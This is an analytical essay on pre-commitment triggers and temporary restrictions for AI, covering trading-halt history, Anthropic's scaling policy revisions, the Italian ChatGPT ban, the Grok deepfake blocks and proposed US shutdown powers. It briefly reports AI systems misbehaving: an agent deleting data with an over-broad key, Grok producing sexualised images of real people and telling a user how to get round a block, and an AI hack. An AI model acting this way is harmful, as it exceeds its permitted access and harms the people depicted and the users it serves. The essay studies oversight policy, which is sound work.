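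The objection partly applies even to fast incidents, because many have slow causes. Johnson reports that the NCSC and other experts attribute the weaknesses behind the recent attacks to decades of neglected maintenance, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds, but the key it used was already in a file and gave far more access than its purpose required. Deleting unused keys and installing overdue patches would probably prevent more fast harm than any emergency rule.

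Even if slow harms outnumber fast ones by a thousand to one, the few harms that are quick, severe and permanent still justify a rule in advance, because a rule written afterwards can protect only people who would be harmed later.

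## Rules that act before the facts are verified

Japan's high-speed trains brake automatically when sensors detect the first tremors of an earthquake. They brake before anyone knows how strong the shaking will be, because by then it may have reached the track. This is a pre-commitment rule, one adopted in advance that fixes what will happen when a stated condition, the trigger, is met. Such a rule doesn't need a date, as Brazil's four-day ban does, but its trigger must be something people or machines can observe.

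### Why people tie their own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up a choice can be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Schelling later studied people who use the same method on themselves. In one of his examples, patients at a Denver clinic could write a letter confessing to their cocaine use and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address the letter to the state board that could take away his licence. The clinic tested patients at random times and sent the letter if it found cocaine.

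In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster defined binding oneself as making one decision now in order to make another more likely later. His example comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He knows he will judge badly when he hears it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him.

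A rule of this kind shortens the response lag because people have already decided what to do. It also makes pressure less likely to delay the response. Without such a rule, a manager who would lose a day's sales by shutting down a system can easily find a reason to wait for more evidence. Customers also benefit from knowing in advance that a service may stop without notice. They can keep a backup, and they have less reason to think they were singled out if it stops.

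But the rule does not speed up detection, and because it takes effect before anyone has verified the danger, it will sometimes impose restrictions when there is no harm to prevent.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a company notices one of its AI agents making odd changes to customer records. If the agent is malfunctioning, each hour of waiting does damage worth h. If it is working properly, each hour of pausing it costs c in lost work. Let p be the probability that something is really wrong. Waiting an hour then costs p × h on average, and pausing costs (1 − p) × c. Pausing is better when the first is larger than the second, which is the same as

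p / (1 − p) > c / h

If h is 20 times c, the company should pause the agent once the probability of a malfunction exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. At exactly that threshold, 20 of every 21 pauses would be false alarms and the policy would break even, so frequent false alarms don't necessarily mean the company set its trigger badly.

The formula assumes that pausing prevents all the damage. If it prevents only half, the odds have to be twice as high, and the threshold rises to 9.1%.

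Even with a low threshold, a rule for a rare danger needs a very distinctive trigger. If the agent malfunctions in one hour out of 10,000, the odds of a malfunction in any given hour are 1 to 9,999 before anyone sees a signal. A signal can raise those odds to 1 to 20 only if it is about 500 times as common in bad hours as in normal ones.

False alarms can also make people take the next alarm less seriously. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher.

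To allow for this, let k be the future harm that one false alarm causes by making people less likely to comply, and T the length of the restriction in hours. The condition becomes

p / (1 − p) > (c + k/T) / h

Suppose c is $1,000, h is $20,000, a pause lasts five hours and each false alarm does $10,000 of damage to future compliance. The threshold then rises from 4.8% to 13%. Shortening the pause doesn't remove this damage, because a five-minute false alarm may annoy people nearly as much as a five-hour one.

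Attackers may be able to set off the trigger themselves. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, which stops thieves from guessing but also lets anyone lock a colleague out by entering wrong passwords. Forged alarms also make any given alarm less likely to be real. In 10,000 hours, the agent above would produce one real alarm and about 20 false ones. If an attacker adds 80 forgeries, only one alarm in 101 is real, and under the formula the company would ignore them all, including the real one. So a trigger should be hard to fake, or the restriction should be mild enough that nobody gains much by provoking it. An attacker who knows the threshold can also stay just below it, for example by guessing four passwords and then waiting.

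### What happened when stock exchanges tried it

Stock exchanges have used such rules for decades, and they record every trade, so their halts are probably the best-measured example.

On 6 May 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a later report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the firm's selling program set its speed by trading volume and ignored the price. Automated traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28pm, the futures exchange's software detected that further trades could push the price too far and stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose,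 although the program kept selling for several minutes.

No such pause protected individual shares. Within 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, some for a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, so the harm was partly reversible. The timing suggests that the five-second pause in futures trading was long enough for buyers to return, though the futures price might have recovered without it.

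US regulators quickly introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes. In May 2012 they approved a more refined rule, limit up-limit down, which took effect from April 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. Trading in the share pauses only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, so the stricter restriction applies only when the problem outlasts the milder one.

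After that rule was approved but before it was introduced, an incomplete software update nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. Knight installed the new software over several days from 27 July 2012 but missed one of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated an old, defective function that was still on that server. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

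According to the SEC's findings, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it triggered nothing, and the account ended up holding positions of more than $6 billion. Without a rule for what to do when the limit was exceeded, staff had to improvise while Knight was losing $10 million a minute. Engineers trying to fix the fault made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

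Price limits alone wouldn't have saved the firm, because it could lose heavily on shares whose prices moved only a little. It needed a limit on its own trading that cut off orders automatically. A company running AI agents needs something closer to that, since the first sign of trouble may be how much an agent is doing rather than visible damage.

### Do traders rush to beat the halt?

China introduced a market-wide halt on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would end trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. Within minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7%. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market traded for less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after it had halted trading on two of its four trading days.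 Its spokesman blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell as the market nears the threshold for a halt.

In theory, someone who wants to sell and fears being locked in by a trading halt will sell before it begins. Their selling pushes the price closer to the limit that triggers the halt, which frightens others. But a known limit can also calm people, because buyers expect a pause in which to look for bargains.

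The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that in Taiwan, where shares could then move at most 7% a day, prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weak, so the rush was mainly to buy. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of stopping trade for the day. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found signs of hurried trading before the New York trading halts of 27 October 1997.

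American halts in March 2020 went better than China's. On four days the S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes, but the index never reached the next limit, at 13%. An industry working group found little sign of a magnet effect. The gap between the two limits may explain much of the difference. After the first halt, the American index could fall another six points before the next one, while China's could fall only two before the market closed for the day. Chinese investors were also new to the rule and already frightened, so the design can't be the only cause.

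An AI developer that announces a trigger might cause a similar rush. Customers could hurry to use a model before it is restricted, or the developer could hurry to release one before tests show that it has crossed a threshold. The Taiwanese and Spanish results suggest that the rush depends on how burdensome people expect the restriction to be, which is a reason to keep the first steps short and mild.

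### If-then commitments

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, helped develop a version of this idea for AI companies with METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of AI models. He set it out for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if necessary until they are ready. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six capabilities that might trigger such commitments.

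Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does, and a company has to slow down only if it reaches the trigger. Karnofsky also hoped, as he recalled in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that an approaching trigger would act as a deadline and make developers build protections sooner.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. That early version committed the company to pausing if a model approached the next danger level before the protections were ready. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

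A rule of this kind has had a real effect at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. Under the formula, a company should act this way when waiting could be catastrophic and the main downsides of the protections are some expense and some wrongly refused questions.

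Pausing is a far greater sacrifice, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to do so. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The strictest measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay a model in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals, but it admits it will often lack the information to know whether it is.

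Anthropic had a second reason, which is relevant to every rule of this kind. Williams and Freund explain that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly protections or even a pause. The commitment was supposed to protect the decision to pause from commercial pressure. Instead, that pressure shifted to the decision about whether the trigger had been met, which Anthropic also made. The Denver clinic avoided this problem by having a laboratory, rather than the patient, read the test.

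Other developers have kept similar flexibility. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, so a model's unusual ability to sway voters would no longer trigger the framework's requirements.

### Who holds the rope

Critics saw the removal of the pause commitment as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always allowed for escape clauses. Anthropic's policy did contain one, in a footnote that at first applied only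 in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic widened it in the second version to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

The commenter's main complaint was that a company has not committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". That is true in the strict sense of the word. Ulysses needed a crew that would refuse his orders, and Elster later stressed in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitutions usually bind people other than those who write them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy also provides for anonymous reports by staff, a roughly annual outside check on whether the company followed its procedures, and a public list of changes. These measures make it visible when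 the company breaks a commitment, but none lets an outsider enforce one.

California's SB 53 gives safety commitments some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has also written a separate document to meet its legal duties, so SB 53 may not cover promises that appear only in its voluntary policy.

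Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but later accepted it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. Their view of Anthropic's choice is reasonable, but it reflects badly on voluntary triggers for expensive actions, since it implies that the promise to pause was weakest when people most wanted it.

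### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's hardest trigger to define has been the one for AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive faster. The company has changed it repeatedly:

| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically faster progress |
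| February 2026 | AI that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Revised measure of the same idea |
| July 2026 | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of AI and likely to speed up further; or AI able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost |

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Each year's gain multiplies the previous year's, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year by the company's measure of effective computing power, at double the rate they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

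In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the report's numbers that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

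METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's *Updated Review* of the previous report, the February edition, objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

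In METR's own estimate for October 2026, most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

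Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that the threshold had already been crossed (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic reached a slightly different conclusion four days later, stating in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and what it expected of later models rather than on what it had seen current ones do. The day before, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

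Acting on expectations makes sense here. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators and that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Almost four months passed between 15 July and 10 November. At double speed, that is nearly eight months of ordinary progress, so a company that waits for proof may be regulating models it has already replaced. However, a forecast depends on the judgement of whoever makes it, and is harder for outsiders to examine than a measurement they can access. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

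The data also can't show whether the threshold of 2.0 has been crossed, because the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9. Under the formula, the decision would depend instead on how likely a dangerous acceleration is and how much of a burden the response would be. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for sabotage and security threats. Such precautions are a fairly small burden, so "plausible" should have been enough to start them in July. A pause would need much stronger evidence. If a needless month's pause does as much harm as a month of unchecked danger, c equals h and the probability threshold is 50%.

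It is unclear how much the November declaration changed. The policy requires an outside review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic has declared that its overall progress, not any particular model, crossed it. As of the filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

### Choosing the wrong trigger early

People who write a rule before an incident have to guess what the incident will look like, and they often guess badly. The first American market-wide trading halts, introduced in 1988, depended on how many points the Dow Jones index fell. A fall of 250 points, then about 12%, would stop trading for an hour. Regulators later raised the first limit to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that by October 1997 this was only about 4.5%. On October 27, the Dow hit that limit and trading stopped for half an hour. Within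 half an hour of reopening, the index hit the second limit and the market closed early. Many observers thought the halts were unnecessary, and regulators switched to percentages the following spring.

AI developers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's first policy treated an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter protections. A year later the company decided that the abilities it had described did not justify those protections, and treated them as a reason for further tests instead. The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' values, and argues that models have now met or nearly met them, so companies should pause. But nobody made those commitments, and it is hard to tell whether people have grown used to real warnings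 or the imagined triggers were too sensitive. An AI that deceives a researcher in a contrived test is much less dangerous than one that deceives its users for months.

Karnofsky argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024) that companies should publish imperfect rules early and improve them, as they do with products. The history of stock market trading halts mostly supports him. If exchanges had waited for a perfect trigger in 1988, they would have had none. The first trigger was set in index points, which was a bad choice, but regulators could see why it had failed and replace it. They have since changed the limits again, and the 2020 halts worked reasonably well.

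However, exchanges learn from frequent price swings, most of which do little lasting harm, while an AI developer may get no second chance after a catastrophe. A developer revising its own trigger also stands to lose billions if that trigger takes effect, unlike the regulators who revised the trading halts. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of a security standard that it was about to apply for the first time. It released Opus 4 under that standard eight days later. On 8 July 2026, it specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet its research threshold, even if AI were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be. METR thinks the company may have crossed the threshold by 15 July.

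Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change. It said the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users rather than from a few employees who might steal the model, and that the research threshold was meant to catch progress that feeds on itself. But outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one when it comes a week before the rule would apply. A developer could make the difference clearer by letting stricter rules take effect immediately and looser ones only after, say, 90 days. Under that rule, Opus 4 would have had to meet the original security standard or wait until August.

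## Temporary restrictions on AI systems

A temporary restriction is a limit that takes effect before the facts are settled and ends on a set date or after a review. Its terms cover who may impose it, on what evidence, for how long, and how it ends. The law usually fixes all four for an election blackout: parliament imposes it without needing evidence, and it lasts about a day and ends when the polls close.

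Restrictions on AI systems have been much vaguer:

| Restriction | Who imposed it | Main evidence | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | A data breach and apparent violations of privacy law | Four weeks | OpenAI met a list of conditions |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Communications ministry | Fake sexual images already in public view | 22 days | X made written commitments |
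| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Communications regulator | The same, plus replies from the companies that it found inadequate | 12 days | X gave assurances |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic, its developer | Mainly the company's own tests | Nine weeks | Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards |

None of the four restrictions began with an end date. Each lasted until whoever imposed it was satisfied, so its length depended largely on what would satisfy them.

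### Ten days to block ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's president signed the order alone under a rule for urgent cases, and the board ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The ban took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. OpenAI had 20 days to report how it had complied, and it blocked Italian users in the meantime.

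Besides complaining about the breach, the Garante alleged that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on people's data, told them too little about it and did not check users' ages. The allegations were serious, but most were hardly emergencies. OpenAI had already trained the model, and blocking Italians did not remove anyone's data from it. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, the lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the Garante's president had claimed the matter was too urgent for the board to meet but had never explained why.

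The conditions for lifting the restriction were much clearer. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement from April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain its use of data, let users and non-users exercise their rights over it, and settle the legal basis for training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data, and an age check.

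The full investigation was much slower (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign, partly because it found that OpenAI had not run the one the regulator had demanded in 2023. OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount. On 18 March 2026, almost three years after the emergency order, the court annulled the whole decision.

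The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company with a base in one member state normally answers to that state's authority for conduct that affects several countries. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian proceedings began. The court ruled that the Garante should then have handed the case over. A change of base no longer matters once an authority has made its final decision, so this objection would have failed if the Garante had finished within ten months of its emergency order.

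The annulled fine was the only final decision of its kind in Europe, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The temporary order had changed OpenAI's service within a month, while the full procedure took three years and ended with no penalty. But without a ruling on the merits, nobody can say whether the temporary order was justified or a false alarm.

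### Millions of images before the first block

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made by Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where anyone could ask it to alter a photo. Users asked it to undress women and children in real photos, and it posted the results in public.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, covered a slightly longer period and also counted images of men and children. It found that about 65%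 of a random sample of 20,000 images were sexualised, 101 of them showing children. From this it estimated a total of about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the three million estimate to 190 a minute.

This harm was quick to verify because the images were public and anyone could see what they were. Malaysia's communications regulator sent a notice to X on 3 January and another to xAI on 8 January, and found both replies insufficient, according to Fortune (2026). On 5 January, the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 images. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger.

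Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, after the worst had passed. On 8 January X had restricted image-making through Grok's account to paying users, which sharply cut the number of sexualised images. At 190 a minute, Grok made about 1.4 million of them in the five days between Malaysia's first notice and X's restriction. Almost all of that delay was response lag. An immediate Malaysian block would have prevented only a small part of the total, since most of the people making the images were outside Malaysia.

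Other governments investigated Grok without blocking it, and TechSpot listed France, the UK, India, Australia and Brazil among them. Britain's media regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Malaysia investigated Grok and also blocked it, describing the block as a preventive and proportionate measure while the legal process continued, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. An investigation can deter other companies if it ends in a large fine, but it does not help people whose pictures users are altering in the meantime. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, called the Malaysian and Indonesian blocks a shift from late adoption to early action in Southeast Asia. The two countries did act early compared with other governments, but only after users had begun making the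 images.

### Lifting the blocks on a promise

Malaysian officials met representatives of X on 21 January and restored access to Grok two days later. The regulator relied on "initial assurances" and said it would keep monitoring the service, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). The communications minister told parliament that X had promised nobody could use Grok to make sexual content.

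Elsewhere, X had only partly kept that promise. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. A week earlier, X had said it would block such images in places where they were illegal, so Malaysians may have had better protection, but the regulator had had little time to check.

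Indonesia did not unblock Grok until 1 February. By then, X had promised in writing to strengthen its technical safeguards, limit some features and set up incident response procedures. A ministry official told the state news agency ANTARA that the letter was "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", and that the ministry would block Grok again if it found violations.

An authority can reasonably lift a block based on a company's promise if it then checks that the company has kept the promise, and can restore the block quickly. It doesn't have to prove that a product is safe before letting people use it again. But the company knows that the authority will find a second block harder to justify once the authority has announced that the problem is solved. A regulator that received only 17 complaints, as Malaysia's did, also can't rely on complaints to find out whether the safeguards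 work.

### How users got round the blocks

People in Malaysia could still use Grok through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Grok's account posted a reply to a user there saying that the block was easy to get round. Neither government blocked X itself, so people could still see images that users elsewhere had made with Grok.

The best measurements come from Italy's ban on ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that searches for tools that get round internet blocks rose significantly after the ban, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. They also compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, which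 suggests that many quickly got round the ban or switched to another tool.

It is uncertain how much programmers' output fell when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done.

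As with Canada's election embargo, a block that some people evade can still do some good, especially when a harm depends on large numbers of casual users. People made so many images with Grok because it was free and took one public message. Requiring payment cut the number significantly, even though it was a weak barrier. A block that a VPN can defeat would probably also stop many people from making such images on impulse, though not somebody determined to humiliate a particular person.

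### A nine-week head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it thought the model could help attackers break into computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called this "differential access".

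Outsiders could check some of the evidence for the restriction. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found the model more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

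Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. A security startup reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show Mythos's abilities. The maintainers of curl, who had already used other AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. In effect, Anthropic replaced a limit on who could use such a model with a limit on what they could use it for.

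Defenders clearly used some of those nine weeks. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models like Mythos had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of its models probably explains some of the rise, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. But which model found them matters little for judging whether defenders used the time.

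They made less progress on repairs, which were still far behind in November. The restriction lasted 63 days, less time than organisations typically take to patch even flaws that attackers are already exploiting. So the delay helped companies with large security teams much more than it helped volunteers or the businesses that rely on their software.

A longer restriction might have helped, but only until a rival released something equally capable. Epoch AI's central estimates put Mythos about four months ahead of GPT-5.5, so the restriction may have lasted for half of Anthropic's lead. The estimates are too uncertain to settle this, and the safeguards on Fable 5 kept its general release from giving attackers all of Mythos's capabilities. The weakest part of the arrangement was that Anthropic alone decided when to end the restriction, even though it stood to earn a lot from releasing the model.

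### European powers to act before a full finding

European law already lets authorities act on a suspicion. In deciding the OpenAI case, the Rome court mentioned an exception in Article 66 of the GDPR that allows a national authority to take urgent provisional measures to protect people's rights, even when another country's authority is in charge. These measures apply only in its own country and for at most three months. To get a lasting decision quickly, the authority can ask the board of European data protection authorities, which then has two weeks to decide. In 2023, the Garante had used a different article, which sets no maximum length.

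Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order interim measures against a very large platform that appears to have broken the law, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The order must last for a fixed period, but the Commission may renew it.

The Commission has got results just by threatening to use this power. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first giving the Commission the risk assessment the law required. On 22 April the Commission said it intended to suspend the rewards, and gave TikTok two days to respond. TikTok suspended them itself on 24 April and agreed in August to withdraw them from the EU permanently, so the Commission never had to prove that they were addictive.

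The EU's AI Act now lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. Unlike the other two laws, the Act does not set a time limit for such a restriction or treat it as provisional. The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, which might produce a better remedy but would take time in an emergency.

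### Who would have to prove what in the United States

Several proposals would give the US government a similar power, though none had become law by early December 2026. In July, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill followed what its supporters called an unprecedented hack by an OpenAI model (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

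Three later proposals differ mainly in who has to prove something before the government can stop a model, and whether people can use it in the meantime:

| Proposal | Who decides | What somebody must show | The model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk | Stays available |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary must judge that there is an emergency | Stops when the Secretary gives the order |
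| MONITOR Act | A new federal regulator | The developer must win approval | Stays unreleased |

Anthropic had been circulating its draft bill privately until Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a court with its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That omission matters less than it seems, because a court that has found an imminent catastrophe already knows what harm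 a delay could cause. The requirement that the danger be imminent is a bigger problem, because by the time the department can prove imminence, it may be too late to prevent the catastrophe.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the later draft with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months, while the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. During those 18 months, the Commerce Secretary could therefore halt a model without help from the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence.

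A higher standard of proof delays action even when everyone works quickly. Suppose officials start with a 1% suspicion that a model is dangerous and that, if it is, each day of investigation doubles the odds. The number of days they need to reach a probability p is then

log₂(99 × p / (1 − p))

| Probability needed | Days of investigation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 10.9 |

Raising the standard from 5% to 95% adds eight and a half days. At the rate Grok was producing sexualised images, that is about 2.3 million more. A court hearing would also add response lag, because a judge who owes the officials no deference has to examine the evidence afresh. But the lower standard would produce more false alarms.

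The MONITOR Act removes this delay for new models, because nobody can use one until the regulator has approved it. If checking is slow, the developer has to wait, and so do people who would have benefited from a safe model. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. But approval before release does little about a danger that appears months later, so the government would still need the power to stop a model already in use.

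A fast court procedure could avoid much of the conflict between speed and proof. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. The order normally expires within 14 days, and a judge may extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. A similar rule for AI could let an official halt a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

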